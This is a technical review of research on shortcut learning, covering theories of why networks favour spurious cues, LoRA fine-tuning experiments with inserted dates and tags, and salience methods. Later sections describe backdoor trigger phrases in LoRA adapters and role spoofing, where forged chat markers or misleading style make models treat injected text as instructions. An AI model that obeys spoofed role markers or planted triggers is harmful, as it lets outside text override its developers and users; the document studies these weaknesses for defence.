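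The proof assumes that exceptions become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows, with $\lambda$ much smaller than $1/\log d$. The reason is that growth in Phase II is proportional to

$$1 - \lambda - \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the average size of the network's margins. Growth stops at $\gamma = \ln((1-\lambda)/\lambda)$, which is the log-odds that the third value deserves. The margin reaches about $\log\log d$ by the end of the run, so continued growth requires $\lambda$ to be below roughly $1/\log d$.

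The theorem therefore has little bearing on a token that is wrong 10% of the time, because it applies in a limit where the token is almost as reliable as the content. It also describes the network after a certain amount of training and doesn't rule out that the network learns the XOR later.

### When exceptions remain common

LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary results for a constant share of exceptions. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough share, the weight on the third value rose and then fell, and several hidden units learned the XOR at around step 500, while others kept using the third value.

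They also analyse a simplified version with a single hidden unit. Once the third value has reached its correct log-odds $\gamma^*$, the XOR weight grows exponentially at the rate

$$R = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\gamma^*.$$

The factor $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$ is the average residual when a network gives an imperfect token a weight that exactly matches its reliability. The table applies the formula to an XOR weight that starts at 0.001, with a learning rate of 0.05.

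| Share of exceptions | Log-odds of the third value | Growth rate of the XOR weight | Steps until the XOR overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.40 | about 370 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.091 | about 1,700 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.014 | about 11,400 |

The simplified version leaves out interactions between units, so only the trend is informative. With a hundredth as many exceptions, the harder feature needs about 30 times as much training to take over. Someone who stops training early could conclude that the network doesn't use the content, when it is slowly learning to. Most of Chou and Hoang's two-layer transformers, trained on data with 10% exceptions, also learned the true rule eventually.

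*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) emphasises the amount of data instead of the length of training. It treats learning as compression, which minimises the number of bits needed to describe a rule plus the number needed to correct its errors on the training labels. A complex rule takes more bits to describe, so it lowers the total only if it saves correction bits on enough examples.

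For example, correcting the labels takes about 0.47 bits per example when a token predicts them with 90% accuracy, and about 0.14 bits when the content predicts them with 98% accuracy. If the content rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe, the total length of the rule and its corrections becomes shorter than the token's at about 30,500 examples. If the token is always right, it needs no corrections, so the content rule's total is always longer. Kasetty and colleagues found that networks on a semi-synthetic benchmark used different features as the amount of data changed, in the order the theory predicts.

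Unlike an optimal compressor, a network has limited time to find the best rule. Paren found that, with a fixed number of training steps, giving a transformer more distinct examples could slow its learning enough to lower its final accuracy. So even if more data makes the content worth learning, a network may not learn it in time.

### Shortcuts as the patterns a network learns fastest

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) explains the preference for easy features with the neural tangent kernel. This kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. It can be split into eigenfunctions, which are patterns of output across the data that the network learns independently of one another. In very wide networks trained with squared error, the remaining error in a pattern shrinks as $e^{-\eta s t}$, where $\eta$ is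 the learning rate, $t$ is time and $s$ is the pattern's eigenvalue. The network therefore learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

Lim and colleagues calculate the eigenvalues for a linear network whose training examples form clusters. The largest eigenvalues belong to patterns that match the largest clusters. If most examples have a token that agrees with the label, the clusters where the two agree are the largest, and the network learns their pattern first.

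The preference can also remain after training. Suppose that the cluster centres lie at right angles to each other at distance 1 from the origin, and that $\pi_k$ is the share of examples in cluster $k$. The final weight on the direction of that cluster then has the size

$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k}{V + \pi_k},$$

where $V$ is the average variance within clusters. With $V = 1$, a cluster with 45% of the examples gets 6.5 times the weight of a cluster with 5%. With $V = 0.01$, the ratio is only 1.2. The imbalance thus depends on examples varying within their clusters.

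Lim and colleagues use this result to argue against a purely margin-based explanation. Their argument concerns spectral decoupling, which penalises large logits. When the penalty $\kappa$ is very strong, every logit $f$ is close to zero, where cross-entropy is almost a straight line:

$$\ln(1+e^{-yf}) + \frac{\kappa}{2}f^2 \approx \ln 2 - \frac{yf}{2} + \frac{\kappa}{2}f^2.$$

Minimising this is equivalent to fitting $f$ to $y/(2\kappa)$ by least squares, so the decision boundary becomes the same as with squared error. Squared error doesn't reward ever larger margins, but it still gives large clusters more weight, as the formula above shows. The researchers confirmed that a strong penalty moved the boundary of a small ReLU network to the one that squared error produces.

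This shows that pressure for large margins isn't the only possible cause, but it doesn't refute Puli and colleagues. In their data, the content feature equals the label exactly, so a rule that uses the content alone can reach zero squared error. Spectral decoupling should therefore work there, and it did. In the clustered data, the examples vary too much for such a solution. The least-squares weights are also the best linear rule for that training distribution, so part of what Lim and colleagues call shortcut bias is a correct response to the data.

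The researchers measured availability on real images by how closely a set of labels matches the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. In Waterbirds and CelebA, shortcut labels scored higher than the true labels. But the researchers had found the shortcut labels by inspecting the trained network's predictions, so the higher scores are unsurprising. Their test on handwritten digits with a patch in the corner gave a cleaner result. They varied the patch from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels, and larger patches had higher availability.

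### Full batches and mini-batches

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, by Li, Gai and Zhang, proposes that full-batch gradient descent favours shortcuts, while the noise in mini-batch training favours core features. Full-batch gradient descent calculates each update from all the training examples. Mini-batch training uses a small random group, which makes the updates noisier.

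In this model, each training example is a player in a game with two strategies. Its gradient can strengthen either a part of the network that detects the core feature or a part that detects the shortcut. Its payoff is the resulting fall in its own loss. Examples tend to switch to the strategy that gave the higher payoff, but they occasionally switch at random.

In the game's two stable outcomes, either all examples follow the core feature or all follow the shortcut. Payoffs can be higher when all follow the core feature, but an example that follows it while most others follow the shortcut does badly. With full batches, every example's payoff depends on the same average of all the others, and the population ends up on the shortcut. When groups are random, some consist mostly of examples that follow the core feature. Those examples get high payoffs, so use of the core feature can spread.

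The theorems make the strong assumption that the two parts of the network already exist and are separate. The mini-batch theorem also assumes that the core strategy yields a greater benefit than the shortcut when the update favours each strategy's own part of the network, which is close to assuming that the core feature is the better one to learn. Li, Gai and Zhang acknowledge that their random groups correspond only approximately to real mini-batches.

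One experiment used a version of Colored MNIST in which colour agreed with the label 90% of the time. The network's gradients separated the examples by colour after full-batch training, but by digit after training with mini-batches of 128. Test accuracy was 97.10% with full batches and 98.06% with mini-batches.

A network that used only colour would score about 90% on this test, so both networks had learned a good deal about the digits. The one-point difference is small, and a fair comparison has to give both networks the same number of updates, because one pass through the data produces one update with full-batch training but hundreds with mini-batches. Li, Gai and Zhang also report that their measure of shortcut bias falls as batches get smaller, which supports the theory more directly.

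### Where the explanations conflict

The explanations make different predictions about changes to training:

| Explanation | Why the shortcut wins | Smaller batches | Squared error instead of cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margins (Puli and colleagues) | It fits most examples with small weights | No clear effect | Should help if the content is exact |
| Kernel (Lim and colleagues) | It matches the largest clusters | No effect on the final solution | Reliance remains if examples vary |
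| XOR (LaBonte and Muthukumar) | It correlates with the label on its own | Outside the theorem, which requires large batches | Outside the theorem |
| Game (Li, Gai and Zhang) | It pays better while other examples follow it | Favours the content | Already assumed in the analysis |

The XOR theorem and the game-theoretic account don't contradict each other directly. The theorem requires batches so large that their gradients contain little noise, and the game-theoretic account predicts that the shortcut wins under the same condition. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations are harder to reconcile with the game-theoretic account. They used batches of 5,000 throughout, and the network still learned the XOR once exceptions were common enough, so noise from small batches can't be necessary for learning the harder feature.

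Shah and colleagues' experiments also count against the idea that small batches are sufficient. Their search included batch size, and the networks it selected still ignored the better features. The game-theoretic account could still be right if the search didn't try small enough batches, or if the account's assumption about payoffs doesn't hold for slab features.

A researcher could test these explanations together by inserting a token that predicts the correct label 90% of the time into film reviews, then varying the batch size while keeping the learning rate and number of updates the same. At many points during training, the researcher would record how often the network follows the token on a conflict test set. If smaller batches made the network follow the token less often at every stage, that would support the game-theoretic account. If only the share of exceptions mattered, that would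 favour the XOR analysis.

Repeating the experiment with squared error would test the margin explanation. If reliance on the token stayed the same, large margins would not be the main cause. The researcher would also need to estimate how much the model should rely on the token, because the content of real reviews is not a perfect predictor either.

### What does "simple" mean for an ordered pair?

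All of these explanations depend on some idea of which features are easy, and the ordered-pair shortcut tests several of them. In this design by Bastings and colleagues, only the order of #0 and #1 determines the label, so the presence of either token alone doesn't predict it, just as neither of the first two values in the XOR does alone. Yet BERT and the LSTM learned the rule almost perfectly.

A feature can therefore be easy enough to become a shortcut even if it can't be read from single words. Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't help if we describe a text by its word counts, because no boundary can separate two texts with identical counts.

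A token's position gives a partial clue. If #0 appears near the start of a text, it is more likely to come before the other token. If both positions are random, guessing the order from the position of #0 alone would be right 75% of the time in a short text. In a 200-token review, where the design keeps the two tokens within 50 tokens of each other, it would be right about 57% of the time. A network that tracks position could use this clue to get started, but it couldn't reach near-perfect accuracy without comparing the two tokens.

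The rule is simple because it has a short description, "find the first special token and report its label", which fits the compression account. It is also easy for an LSTM, which only has to store which special token came first, but a bag-of-words model can't learn it at all. Availability therefore depends on the network as well as the text, and has to be defined for a particular kind of network, as Hermann and colleagues do. The kernel account can do this in principle, because each architecture has its own kernel.

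The result is consistent with the XOR theorem. In the ordered-pair data, the shortcut depends on a combination of tokens, while many words in the content correlate with the label individually. The networks learned the pair anyway, so easy features don't always suppress harder ones. The content predicts the wrong label in about half of the synthetic examples, and those examples keep producing large residuals until the network learns the order.

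For the same reason, the experiment shows only that networks can learn an ordered pair when nothing else predicts the label, not that they would prefer one to equally or more reliable content. To test that, a researcher could insert a redundant ordered pair into every training review and compare the fall in accuracy on the original validation data with the fall that a redundant single token causes. A smaller fall from the pair would mean that it is less available than the single token, even though networks can learn both almost perfectly.

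## Do large pretrained language models still rely on inserted tokens?

A large language model can often judge a film review before any fine-tuning, so it needs an inserted token less than a network that starts from random weights. Fine-tuning can still teach it to follow one. In an experiment by Mateos Salles and colleagues, adding one date to a review determined the model's answer about 98% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how well such a model judges reviews without a date, which size, pretraining and longer training seem to improve a good deal.

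### What LoRA changes in a model

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of memory in a model with billions of them. LoRA leaves each pretrained weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, then $B$ is 4,096 × $r$ and $A$ is $r$ × 4,096, where $r$ is the rank. Instead of adjusting 16.8 million numbers for this matrix, training adjusts 8,192 at rank 1 and about 524,000 at rank 64.

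The rank also limits what the added part can do. At rank 1, it computes a single number from its input and uses it to scale one fixed pattern of outputs. At rank 64, it can compute 64 such numbers. At a low rank, learning to use either the token or the content might therefore leave less capacity for the other. However, LoRA usually changes many matrices at once, so the total capacity is larger than the rank of one matrix suggests.

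### One date decides the answer

Mateos Salles and colleagues fine-tuned six models of 22 million to 8 billion parameters at ranks 1, 16, 32 and 64, and separately tested a model with 24 billion. Their four datasets were IMDB, financial news with three labels, CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions with five options) and Bias in Bios (biographies to be classified into 28 occupations). They inserted redundant dates, country names or HTML tags that marked only one class.

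In their most striking experiment, every training review in one class contained a date and no review in the other class did. They then put a date into all 25,000 IMDB test reviews, whatever the label:

| Training data | Test reviews labelled negative | Test reviews labelled positive |
|---|---|---|
| No dates | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Dates in negative reviews | 24,686 | 314 |
| Dates in positive reviews | 512 | 24,488 |

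Half of the test reviews are positive, so the model in the second row must have labelled at least 12,186 of the 12,500 positive reviews as negative. It relied on the date despite its pretrained knowledge of sentiment.

These training data made the shortcut as easy as possible, because the presence or absence of a date determined every label. In most of their other experiments, the researchers marked only half of the reviews in the chosen class, so a model has to use the content to classify the unmarked reviews, which make up three quarters of the IMDB training set.

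### What the reported "degradation" measures

For those experiments, the researchers report "accuracy degradation". They test each model on clean examples, then again after inserting tokens the same way as in training, and subtract the first accuracy from the second. Despite its name, the result measures how much accuracy a model gains when the inserted token is present.

A model that already classifies nearly every review correctly has little to gain. The researchers use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for the separate labels. Suppose there are $K$ labels and the test set has tokens in a share $q$ of one class. Only those examples differ between the two tests, so

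$$\text{gap} = \frac{q}{K}\left(R_{\text{token}} - R_{\text{clean}}\right),$$

where $R$ is the model's accuracy on the marked class with or without the token. Since $R_{\text{token}}$ can't exceed 100%, the gap sets an upper limit on clean accuracy:

$$R_{\text{clean}} \le 1 - \frac{K}{q}\,\text{gap}.$$

When half of one class is marked, the largest possible gap is 25 percentage points with two labels, 10 with the five labels of CommonsenseQA, and 1.8 with the 28 occupations of Bias in Bios. The published numbers fit this calculation well. The smallest model's gap on CommonsenseQA was between 9.5 and 10.04 points at every rank (an odd number of questions in the marked class would account for the extra 0.04). No gap on Bias in Bios was larger than 1.06 points, but since the limit there is only 1.8, a gap that small is not evidence of robustness.

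A gap near the limit means the model hardly ever gives the marked label to a clean example. This can happen without much damage to the model. In CommonsenseQA, marking half of one answer's examples leaves that answer correct for only one ninth of the unmarked questions, while each of the others is correct for two ninths. A model that can't answer the questions should therefore never choose that answer when there is no token.

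A gap of zero is also ambiguous. The smallest model had a zero gap at rank 1 on both the financial news and the biographies. It may have ignored the token, or it may have learned almost nothing and given the same answer to every input, which would also produce a gap of zero.

### Do size and training time help?

Mateos Salles and colleagues conclude that larger models and longer training do not remove the problem. The IMDB results below are for heavy insertion, where half of the reviews in one class had tokens added equal to 10% of their length. The last two columns are calculated with the formula above.

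| Model | Parameters | Gap at rank 1 | Gap at rank 64 | Highest possible clean accuracy on the marked class, rank 1 | The same, rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake Arctic XS | 22 million | 20.14 | 6.97 | 19% | 72% |
| OpenELM | 270 million | 18.51 | 1.70 | 26% | 93% |
| Snowflake Arctic L | 335 million | 11.61 | 4.02 | 54% | 84% |
| OpenELM | 3 billion | 8.64 | 1.19 | 65% | 95% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 1.38 | 1.10 | 94% | 96% |
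| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0.95 | 0.85 | 96% | 97% |

At rank 1, the smallest model misclassified at least four fifths of the clean reviews in the marked class. The gap for Llama 3 was a twentieth as large. Larger models within the same family also did better, so size appears to help accuracy on clean text a great deal. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers trained models below a billion parameters for 500 steps and larger ones until they converged.

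The Llama result doesn't show whether the model ignores the dates. If it gets 96% of clean reviews in the marked class right and follows the date whenever there is one, its gap will be about one point. If it gets 99% right and sometimes ignores the date, the gap will be only slightly smaller. To distinguish these cases, the researchers would need to put dates into reviews of the other class, as they did in the experiment with 25,000 dated reviews, and repeat that test for every model size.

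The main evidence that size doesn't prevent this reliance comes from Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters and had a gap of 12.26 points. By the same calculation, it classified at most 51% of clean reviews in the marked class correctly. That is poor for a pretrained model of this size, since Java and colleagues found that a smaller Mistral model was 94.7% accurate on IMDB without fine-tuning. The Mistral Small result comes from a separate experiment with 7,500 training steps, so it isn't directly comparable with the results in the table.

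Training details can evidently matter more than model size. When Mateos Salles and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA, the gap was 6.23 points for Llama 3.2 and 14.79 for the larger OpenELM model, both worse than at any LoRA rank. The two Snowflake models had smaller gaps with full fine-tuning than with LoRA at rank 1. These results make it hard to attribute the gaps to LoRA in particular.

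Longer training reduced the gap. For the smallest model at rank 1, it fell from 20.14 points after 500 steps to 6.95 after 5,000 and 5.27 after 30,000. The limit on clean accuracy in the marked class rises accordingly, from 19% to 79%. At rank 64, the gap fell from 6.97 to 4.34 points. One would expect this levelling off if the model had learned to judge reviews about as well as its size allows but still used the date to correct its remaining mistakes.

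The claim that larger models and longer training do not help is therefore too strong for clean text, and it remains largely untested for text in which the date contradicts the content.

### Why rank seems to work in both directions

The researchers' most surprising claim concerns rank. They report that a higher rank makes a model more susceptible when they insert one token per marked review, and less susceptible when they insert many. Their results for Snowflake Arctic L on IMDB, with half of one class marked, show both patterns and an exception:

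| Inserted text | Amount | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country name | one | 0.67 | 2.07 | 2.91 | 3.00 |
| HTML tag | one | 0.74 | 1.79 | 2.45 | 2.84 |
| Date | one | 4.21 | 4.07 | 3.82 | 3.62 |
| Country names | 10% of length | 8.25 | 4.40 | 4.16 | 3.92 |
| HTML tags | 10% of length | 9.91 | 4.72 | 4.54 | 4.26 |
| Dates | 10% of length | 11.54 | 4.58 | 4.25 | 3.95 |

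With single dates, the gap shrinks slightly as rank rises, which contradicts the first half of the claim. Results are also mixed with DoRA, a variant of LoRA that splits the pretrained weights into a magnitude and a direction and trains the two separately. With one date per marked review, the smallest model's gap rose from 2.23 points at rank 1 to 6.50 at rank 16, then fell to 5.74 at rank 64. The larger Snowflake model's gap fell with each increase in rank.

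Mateos Salles offers a theory of the rank effect in a 2026 thesis that extends this work. It treats an inserted token as a shift of the model's internal representation $\phi(x)$ in a fixed direction $\psi$:

$$\phi(x_{\text{with token}}) = \phi(x) + \alpha\psi.$$

Even a rank-1 update can respond to one direction, but learning the content takes several, so extra rank mostly helps the model learn the content. According to the thesis, training does not push the model to use this extra capacity under light insertion, because the token is enough to minimise the training loss. Under heavy insertion, the token no longer explains all the data, so the content becomes useful.

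This account doesn't fit the experiments well. Light and heavy insertion differed only in the number of tokens within each marked review. Both affected the same share of reviews and left half of the marked class without a token, so the model needed the content equally in both cases. The thesis presents the theory as a set of consistent assumptions, not a proof.

A simpler explanation is that higher rank helps the model learn whatever it had not yet learned. A single country name in a 200-word review is a faint signal, and ordinary reviews mention countries too, so a rank-1 model may barely pick it up. Under light insertion, the smallest model's accuracy on clean text stayed mostly flat as rank increased while its accuracy on marked text rose, which suggests it was learning the token. Under heavy insertion, even a rank-1 model learns the token but has not yet learned much of the content, so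 a higher rank mainly improves its accuracy on clean reviews. This would explain why the rows of the table differ widely at rank 1 but only slightly at rank 64. It would also explain why rank mattered so little after 30,000 steps of heavy insertion, when the smallest model's gaps at all four ranks were between 4.3 and 5.3 points.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, also inserted a phrase that overrode the original label in a small share of the training examples. With the number of marked examples held constant, higher-rank models followed the phrase more reliably, and their accuracy on clean text hardly changed. A larger model from the same family also needed fewer marked examples. Extra capacity can therefore make a model more likely to follow an inserted phrase.

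### Coloured patches in vision-language models

The thesis by Mateos Salles repeats the experiment with CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder trained to give a picture and its caption similar encodings. The task was to classify CIFAR-10 pictures, with a patch in the picture used instead of an inserted token.

The first experiments used only the image encoder. The gap was 0.3 to 0.4 points when 75% of one class's training pictures had patches, and about 10 points when all of them did, which is the largest possible gap for one class out of ten. The encoder had stopped recognising clean pictures of that class, just as BERT stopped recognising world news when Li and colleagues marked every example of it. In both cases, keeping a few clean examples in the training data largely prevented this failure.

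Mateos Salles describes the encoder as fairly robust below full coverage, where the gap was 0.3 to 0.4 points out of a possible 7.5. But a network that classified about 95% of clean pictures correctly and used the patch to correct the rest would also produce that gap. The thesis reports that reliance grows as more classes have patches, but the largest possible gap grows in proportion to the number of marked classes. At full coverage, the gap was about 50 points with five marked classes and 77 to 89 with ten, which is 10 points or slightly less per marked class.

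The full CLIP model behaved very differently. When Mateos Salles fine-tuned both encoders by matching pictures to captions such as "An image of a dog", the gap was typically below a tenth of a point, even when every picture in a class had patches. Larger patches and a checkerboard pattern made no difference.

The thesis credits the matching objective for CLIP's resistance to the patches. It argues that the captions stay fixed and contain no information about the patch, so any update that exploits the patch risks pulling pictures away from their captions. This seems incomplete, because a patch that reveals the class also reveals the right caption, and using it would improve the match. CLIP's starting point may matter more, since it can already match many pictures to simple captions before fine-tuning, which leaves only small errors to drive further learning. A classifier built on the image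 encoder alone first has to learn what its labels mean. One could test this explanation by giving that classifier initial weights derived from the captions. If it then withstood the patches without any caption matching during training, the objective would not be the main cause.

Mateos Salles also asked whether a model can learn a shortcut from examples in its prompt, without changes to its weights. Each prompt to Phi-3.5-vision, which generates text about images, contained labelled example pictures with patches and matching text tokens, followed by a new picture. If the model had learned the association, a patch on the new picture should have raised accuracy, but accuracy tended to fall. The test covered only one model and one image dataset, and the patch itself lowered accuracy by up to 6 points even when the examples had no patches.

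### Does pretraining protect a model?

*When Priors Backfire* tests the effect of pretraining directly, using pictures altered with faint noise to make them unlearnable. It compares a standard image network trained from scratch with the same network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. After training on CIFAR-10 pictures with the error-minimising noise of Huang and colleagues, the network trained from scratch classified 16.4% of clean test pictures correctly, and the pretrained network classified 61.8% correctly. Across six existing kinds of noise, accuracy ranged from 11% to 41% from scratch and from 23% to 83% with pretraining. When fine-tuned on clean pictures instead, the pretrained network reached 84.1%.

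To check that pretraining was responsible, the researchers replaced the pretrained layers with untrained ones. Accuracy on clean pictures fell steadily as they replaced more layers. Fine-tuning on altered pictures changed the pretrained network's weights about as much as fine-tuning on clean pictures did, while the weights of a network trained from scratch changed far less. This fits the idea of a shared error signal. A pretrained network already has useful features for recognising objects, so it can begin to use the content before learning the noise has removed most of the error.

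The protection depends on what the network learned during pretraining. With the same kind of noise in CIFAR-10, a network pretrained on the similar photographs of CIFAR-100 reached 48.6% accuracy, but one pretrained on pictures of house numbers reached only 28.3%. The noise also reduced the accuracy of a network pretrained on ImageNet from 91.0% to 37.6% on house numbers.

A stronger cue can also overcome it. The researchers designed a new kind of noise, BAIT, by adding each class's noise to pictures from other classes and adjusting it until a pretrained network gave those pictures the noise's label. The noise therefore has to be strong enough to override the pictures' content. During the later training, it appears only on pictures of its own class, so it is a redundant cue. It lowered the ImageNet network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures to 14.4%.

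Language models may rely on inserted words rather than treat them as ordinary noise, because they don't have to learn how to detect a date or a symbol. Pretraining didn't stop BERT from relying on a symbol that Li and colleagues put into every training review. The larger language models that Java and colleagues fine-tuned on RegText data kept more of their ability, though the amount varied widely. Pretraining makes it easier to learn or retain the content, but it doesn't discourage a model from using a token that always predicts the correct label.

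### What exactly does the model learn to recognise?

In the experiments with #0 and #1, the inserted token is the same every time, whereas Mateos Salles and colleagues inserted dates that usually differed from one example to the next. The years ranged from 1900 to 2100, which allows about 73,000 dates, so few would appear often enough for the model to memorise them individually. The model must have learned something that dates have in common, perhaps only the arrangement of digits and hyphens. The effect persisted when the researchers used a single date throughout, or a pool of 50 or 100.

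A model trained on a fixed phrase could rely on any part of it, because every part predicts the label equally well. Lelle used a reference to a numbered technical document as the phrase, then tested the trained model on dozens of variants. The model responded almost as strongly when the reference was to another document in the same series, or when the spacing or capitalisation changed. Removing the section number made little difference. But the model rarely responded to references in the same format to other organisations' documents. It had learned to recognise the name of the series, not the structure of the citation.

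Lelle had expected the opposite, reasoning that a low-rank update could store a general pattern more compactly than a specific string. The name of the series is simpler than either. When few training examples contained the phrase, the response was weaker and depended more on the exact wording. As the number of such examples grew, related phrases also triggered the response.

Which part of the phrase the model responded to also varied with the model and the phrase. A small Llama model trained on the same phrase responded mainly to its first word, a common one. When Lelle used a different phrase made of ordinary words, the model learned to respond to a combination of several of them and did not respond to any of the other categories of text in the test.

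A model can learn to rely on any part of an inserted phrase that stays the same across the marked examples, so knowing the phrase is not enough to know which rule the model learned. Testing with only the exact phrase doesn't reveal which part matters. A careful experiment would also remove or replace each part in turn.

### Special tokens as role markers

Chat models depend on special tokens in ordinary use. A conversation reaches the model as one long sequence, in which special tokens mark the start and end of each message and a role word shows whether it comes from the developer's instructions (the system message), the user, or a tool such as a web search. If outside text contains the characters of a marker, software normally converts them to ordinary text tokens instead of the real marker. A model could therefore identify every source correctly from the real markers alone.

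*The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the model should rely on the special token but learns shortcuts from the content instead. The researchers used LoRA to train Llama 3 8B to follow the system message and treat the user's text purely as data, using about 2,300 examples with 50 different system instructions. The model improved on adversarial tests, but its answers hardly changed when the researchers swapped the contents of the two messages, because it was recognising instructions by the type of task they described.

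Adding swapped examples to the training data reduced this problem, but the researchers then found that the model followed whatever came nearest to the start of the text. In one test, putting harmless general sentences before the main instruction reduced the success rate from 100% to below 50%. Adding blank tokens had a similar effect, and so did changing the numbers that mark each token's position without changing the text.

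Wang and colleagues suspect that the role markers are too weak a signal. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, the markers are perfectly predictive but less available than position or type of task. Networks learn #0 and #1 easily because the presence of either one reveals the label. Role markers are present in every conversation, so a model has to connect each stretch of text with the marker before it, which takes an extra step of computation.

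Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, explain why ordinary training doesn't settle the matter. They compare three rules for identifying the source of a message:

- judge by its style and meaning
- read the role word after the latest marker, real or imitation
- read the role word after the latest real marker

A small transformer can provably implement all three rules. The last two produce identical results at every step on conversations without imitation markers, so training on them can't favor the safe rule. Style also usually matches the true source, so the first rule works nearly as well in training.

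In a small artificial version of chat training, a model first relied on style. After researchers trained it on messages whose style was misleading, it relied on markers instead, but it accepted imitation markers as readily as real ones.

They also fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3.5-27B to identify where a piece of text had come from, one on misleading text without markers and the other on text with forged markers. Before this training, the model failed every test with misleading text.

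| Test | Trained on marker-free text | Trained on forged markers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 100% | 100% |
| New misleading text without markers | 100% | 0% |
| Forgeries of the model's own markers | 0% | 100% |
| Other forged markers | 36% | 100% |

A model that used only the real markers would have passed all four tests. Each version had instead learned to resist the kind of deception in its training data. Forged markers and misleading style also confused, to varying degrees, the current commercial models that Edelman and colleagues tested. Greater size and more extensive training have therefore not removed the problem.

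### Cues in generated answers

In all the LoRA insertion experiments described so far, the model chooses from a short list of labels. Mateos Salles and colleagues leave open what happens when a model writes its own answer. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* by putting the cues into the answers. In either 10% or 90% of their training pairs, the correct answer contained an irrelevant date or a particular word, and the incorrect one did not. Some of their datasets instead restricted the correct answers, for example to numbers from 1 to 5.

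The experiments used Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce good answers. DPO and KTO are preference methods, which teach it to favour good answers over bad ones. The experiments covered nine training sets and produced 162 trained models in total.

Accuracy often fell as the cue became more common, but on arithmetic problems it stayed about the same or rose slightly. The preference methods did better than supervised fine-tuning on arithmetic but worse on questions about a document, where they typically scored 30% to 34%, compared with 40% to 48% for supervised fine-tuning. Accuracy fell most clearly when the chosen answers in the training data were all "no answer", an obvious cue that teaches a model to decline. Shuieh and colleagues found some signs that larger models were more robust, but describe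 this as inconclusive.

The comparison between methods needs care because the same data don't contain the same shortcut for each. A preference method uses both good and bad answers, so a model can learn that a date separates them. A model that sees only good answers can learn to add dates, but it can't learn that distinction. Every training set also contained some cues, and accuracy alone can't show whether a model had started to insert dates. Counting the dates in its answers would measure that directly.

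*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes models trained to recall facts about individuals and to reply "I don't know" about people they had not encountered. Stronger spurious correlations in the training data made them worse at both, and models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million. All of these models were smaller than those for which the gaps on IMDB became small.

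Models also pick up such cues from ordinary training data. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models associate certain sentence structures with certain subject areas and rely on this association to perform well. This explanation is speculative for GPT-4o and Llama 4, because the researchers could not confirm that these models had trained on the dataset containing the pattern.

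## Can methods that highlight important words point to the token?

If a network relies on #0, a good salience method should give #0 the highest importance score of any token in the text, even if the developer has never heard of it. But different methods often give different scores for the same prediction. Bastings and colleagues applied four methods to BERT's prediction for a film review that mentions Clint Eastwood. The token "eastwood" got the highest score of any token from one method, the lowest from two, and a middling score from the fourth. A developer couldn't tell from these results whether BERT was judging films by their actors. Researchers can use inserted tokens to check which methods are right.

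### Four ways to score a token

Let $x_i$ be the embedding of token $i$, and $f$ the network's logit for a label. Three of the methods use the gradient

$$g_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},$$

which is a list of numbers, one for each component of the embedding. Each number gives the rate at which the output would change if that component changed slightly.

The **gradient norm** is the length of this list:

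$$\|g_i\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j g_{ij}^2}.$$

A token gets a high score if a small change to its embedding could change the output a lot. The score is never negative, so it doesn't show which label the token supports.

**Gradient times input** multiplies each component of the gradient by the matching component of the embedding and adds up the results:

$$g_i \cdot x_i = \sum_j g_{ij}\,x_{ij}.$$

This estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the output changes linearly with the embedding.

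**Integrated gradients** drops that assumption. It starts from an uninformative baseline $b$, moves to the real text in $m$ small steps, and averages the gradients along the way:

$$(x_i - b_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big(b+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-b)\Big).$$

Integrated gradients is meant to deal with saturation, where the output has levelled off and the gradient is close to zero even though the token matters. If a network's output is the probability $1/(1+e^{-10t})$ and the input $t$ is 1, gradient times input gives a score of about 0.0005. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives about 0.5, which is how much the probability rises as $t$ goes from 0 to 1.

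**LIME** needs no gradients. It makes many copies of the text with random tokens hidden, runs the network on each copy, and fits a linear model to the results by minimising

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Big(f(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2.$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if a copy keeps token $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to copies closer to the original. The score of token $i$ is $w_i$, so a token counts as important if hiding it tends to change the output.

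### Grading a ranking

Bastings and colleagues grade each method with two measures. Let $G$ be the set of $k$ inserted tokens that make up the shortcut in a text, and $\text{top}_r$ the $r$ tokens with the highest scores. Then

$$\text{precision at } k = \frac{|\text{top}_k \cap G|}{k}, \qquad \text{rank} = \min\{r : G \subseteq \text{top}_r\}.$$

Precision at $k$ is the fraction of the top $k$ tokens that belong to the shortcut. The rank is how far down the list a developer has to read to find all of the shortcut's tokens. Both are averaged over the test examples, and the average of the ranks is called the mean rank.

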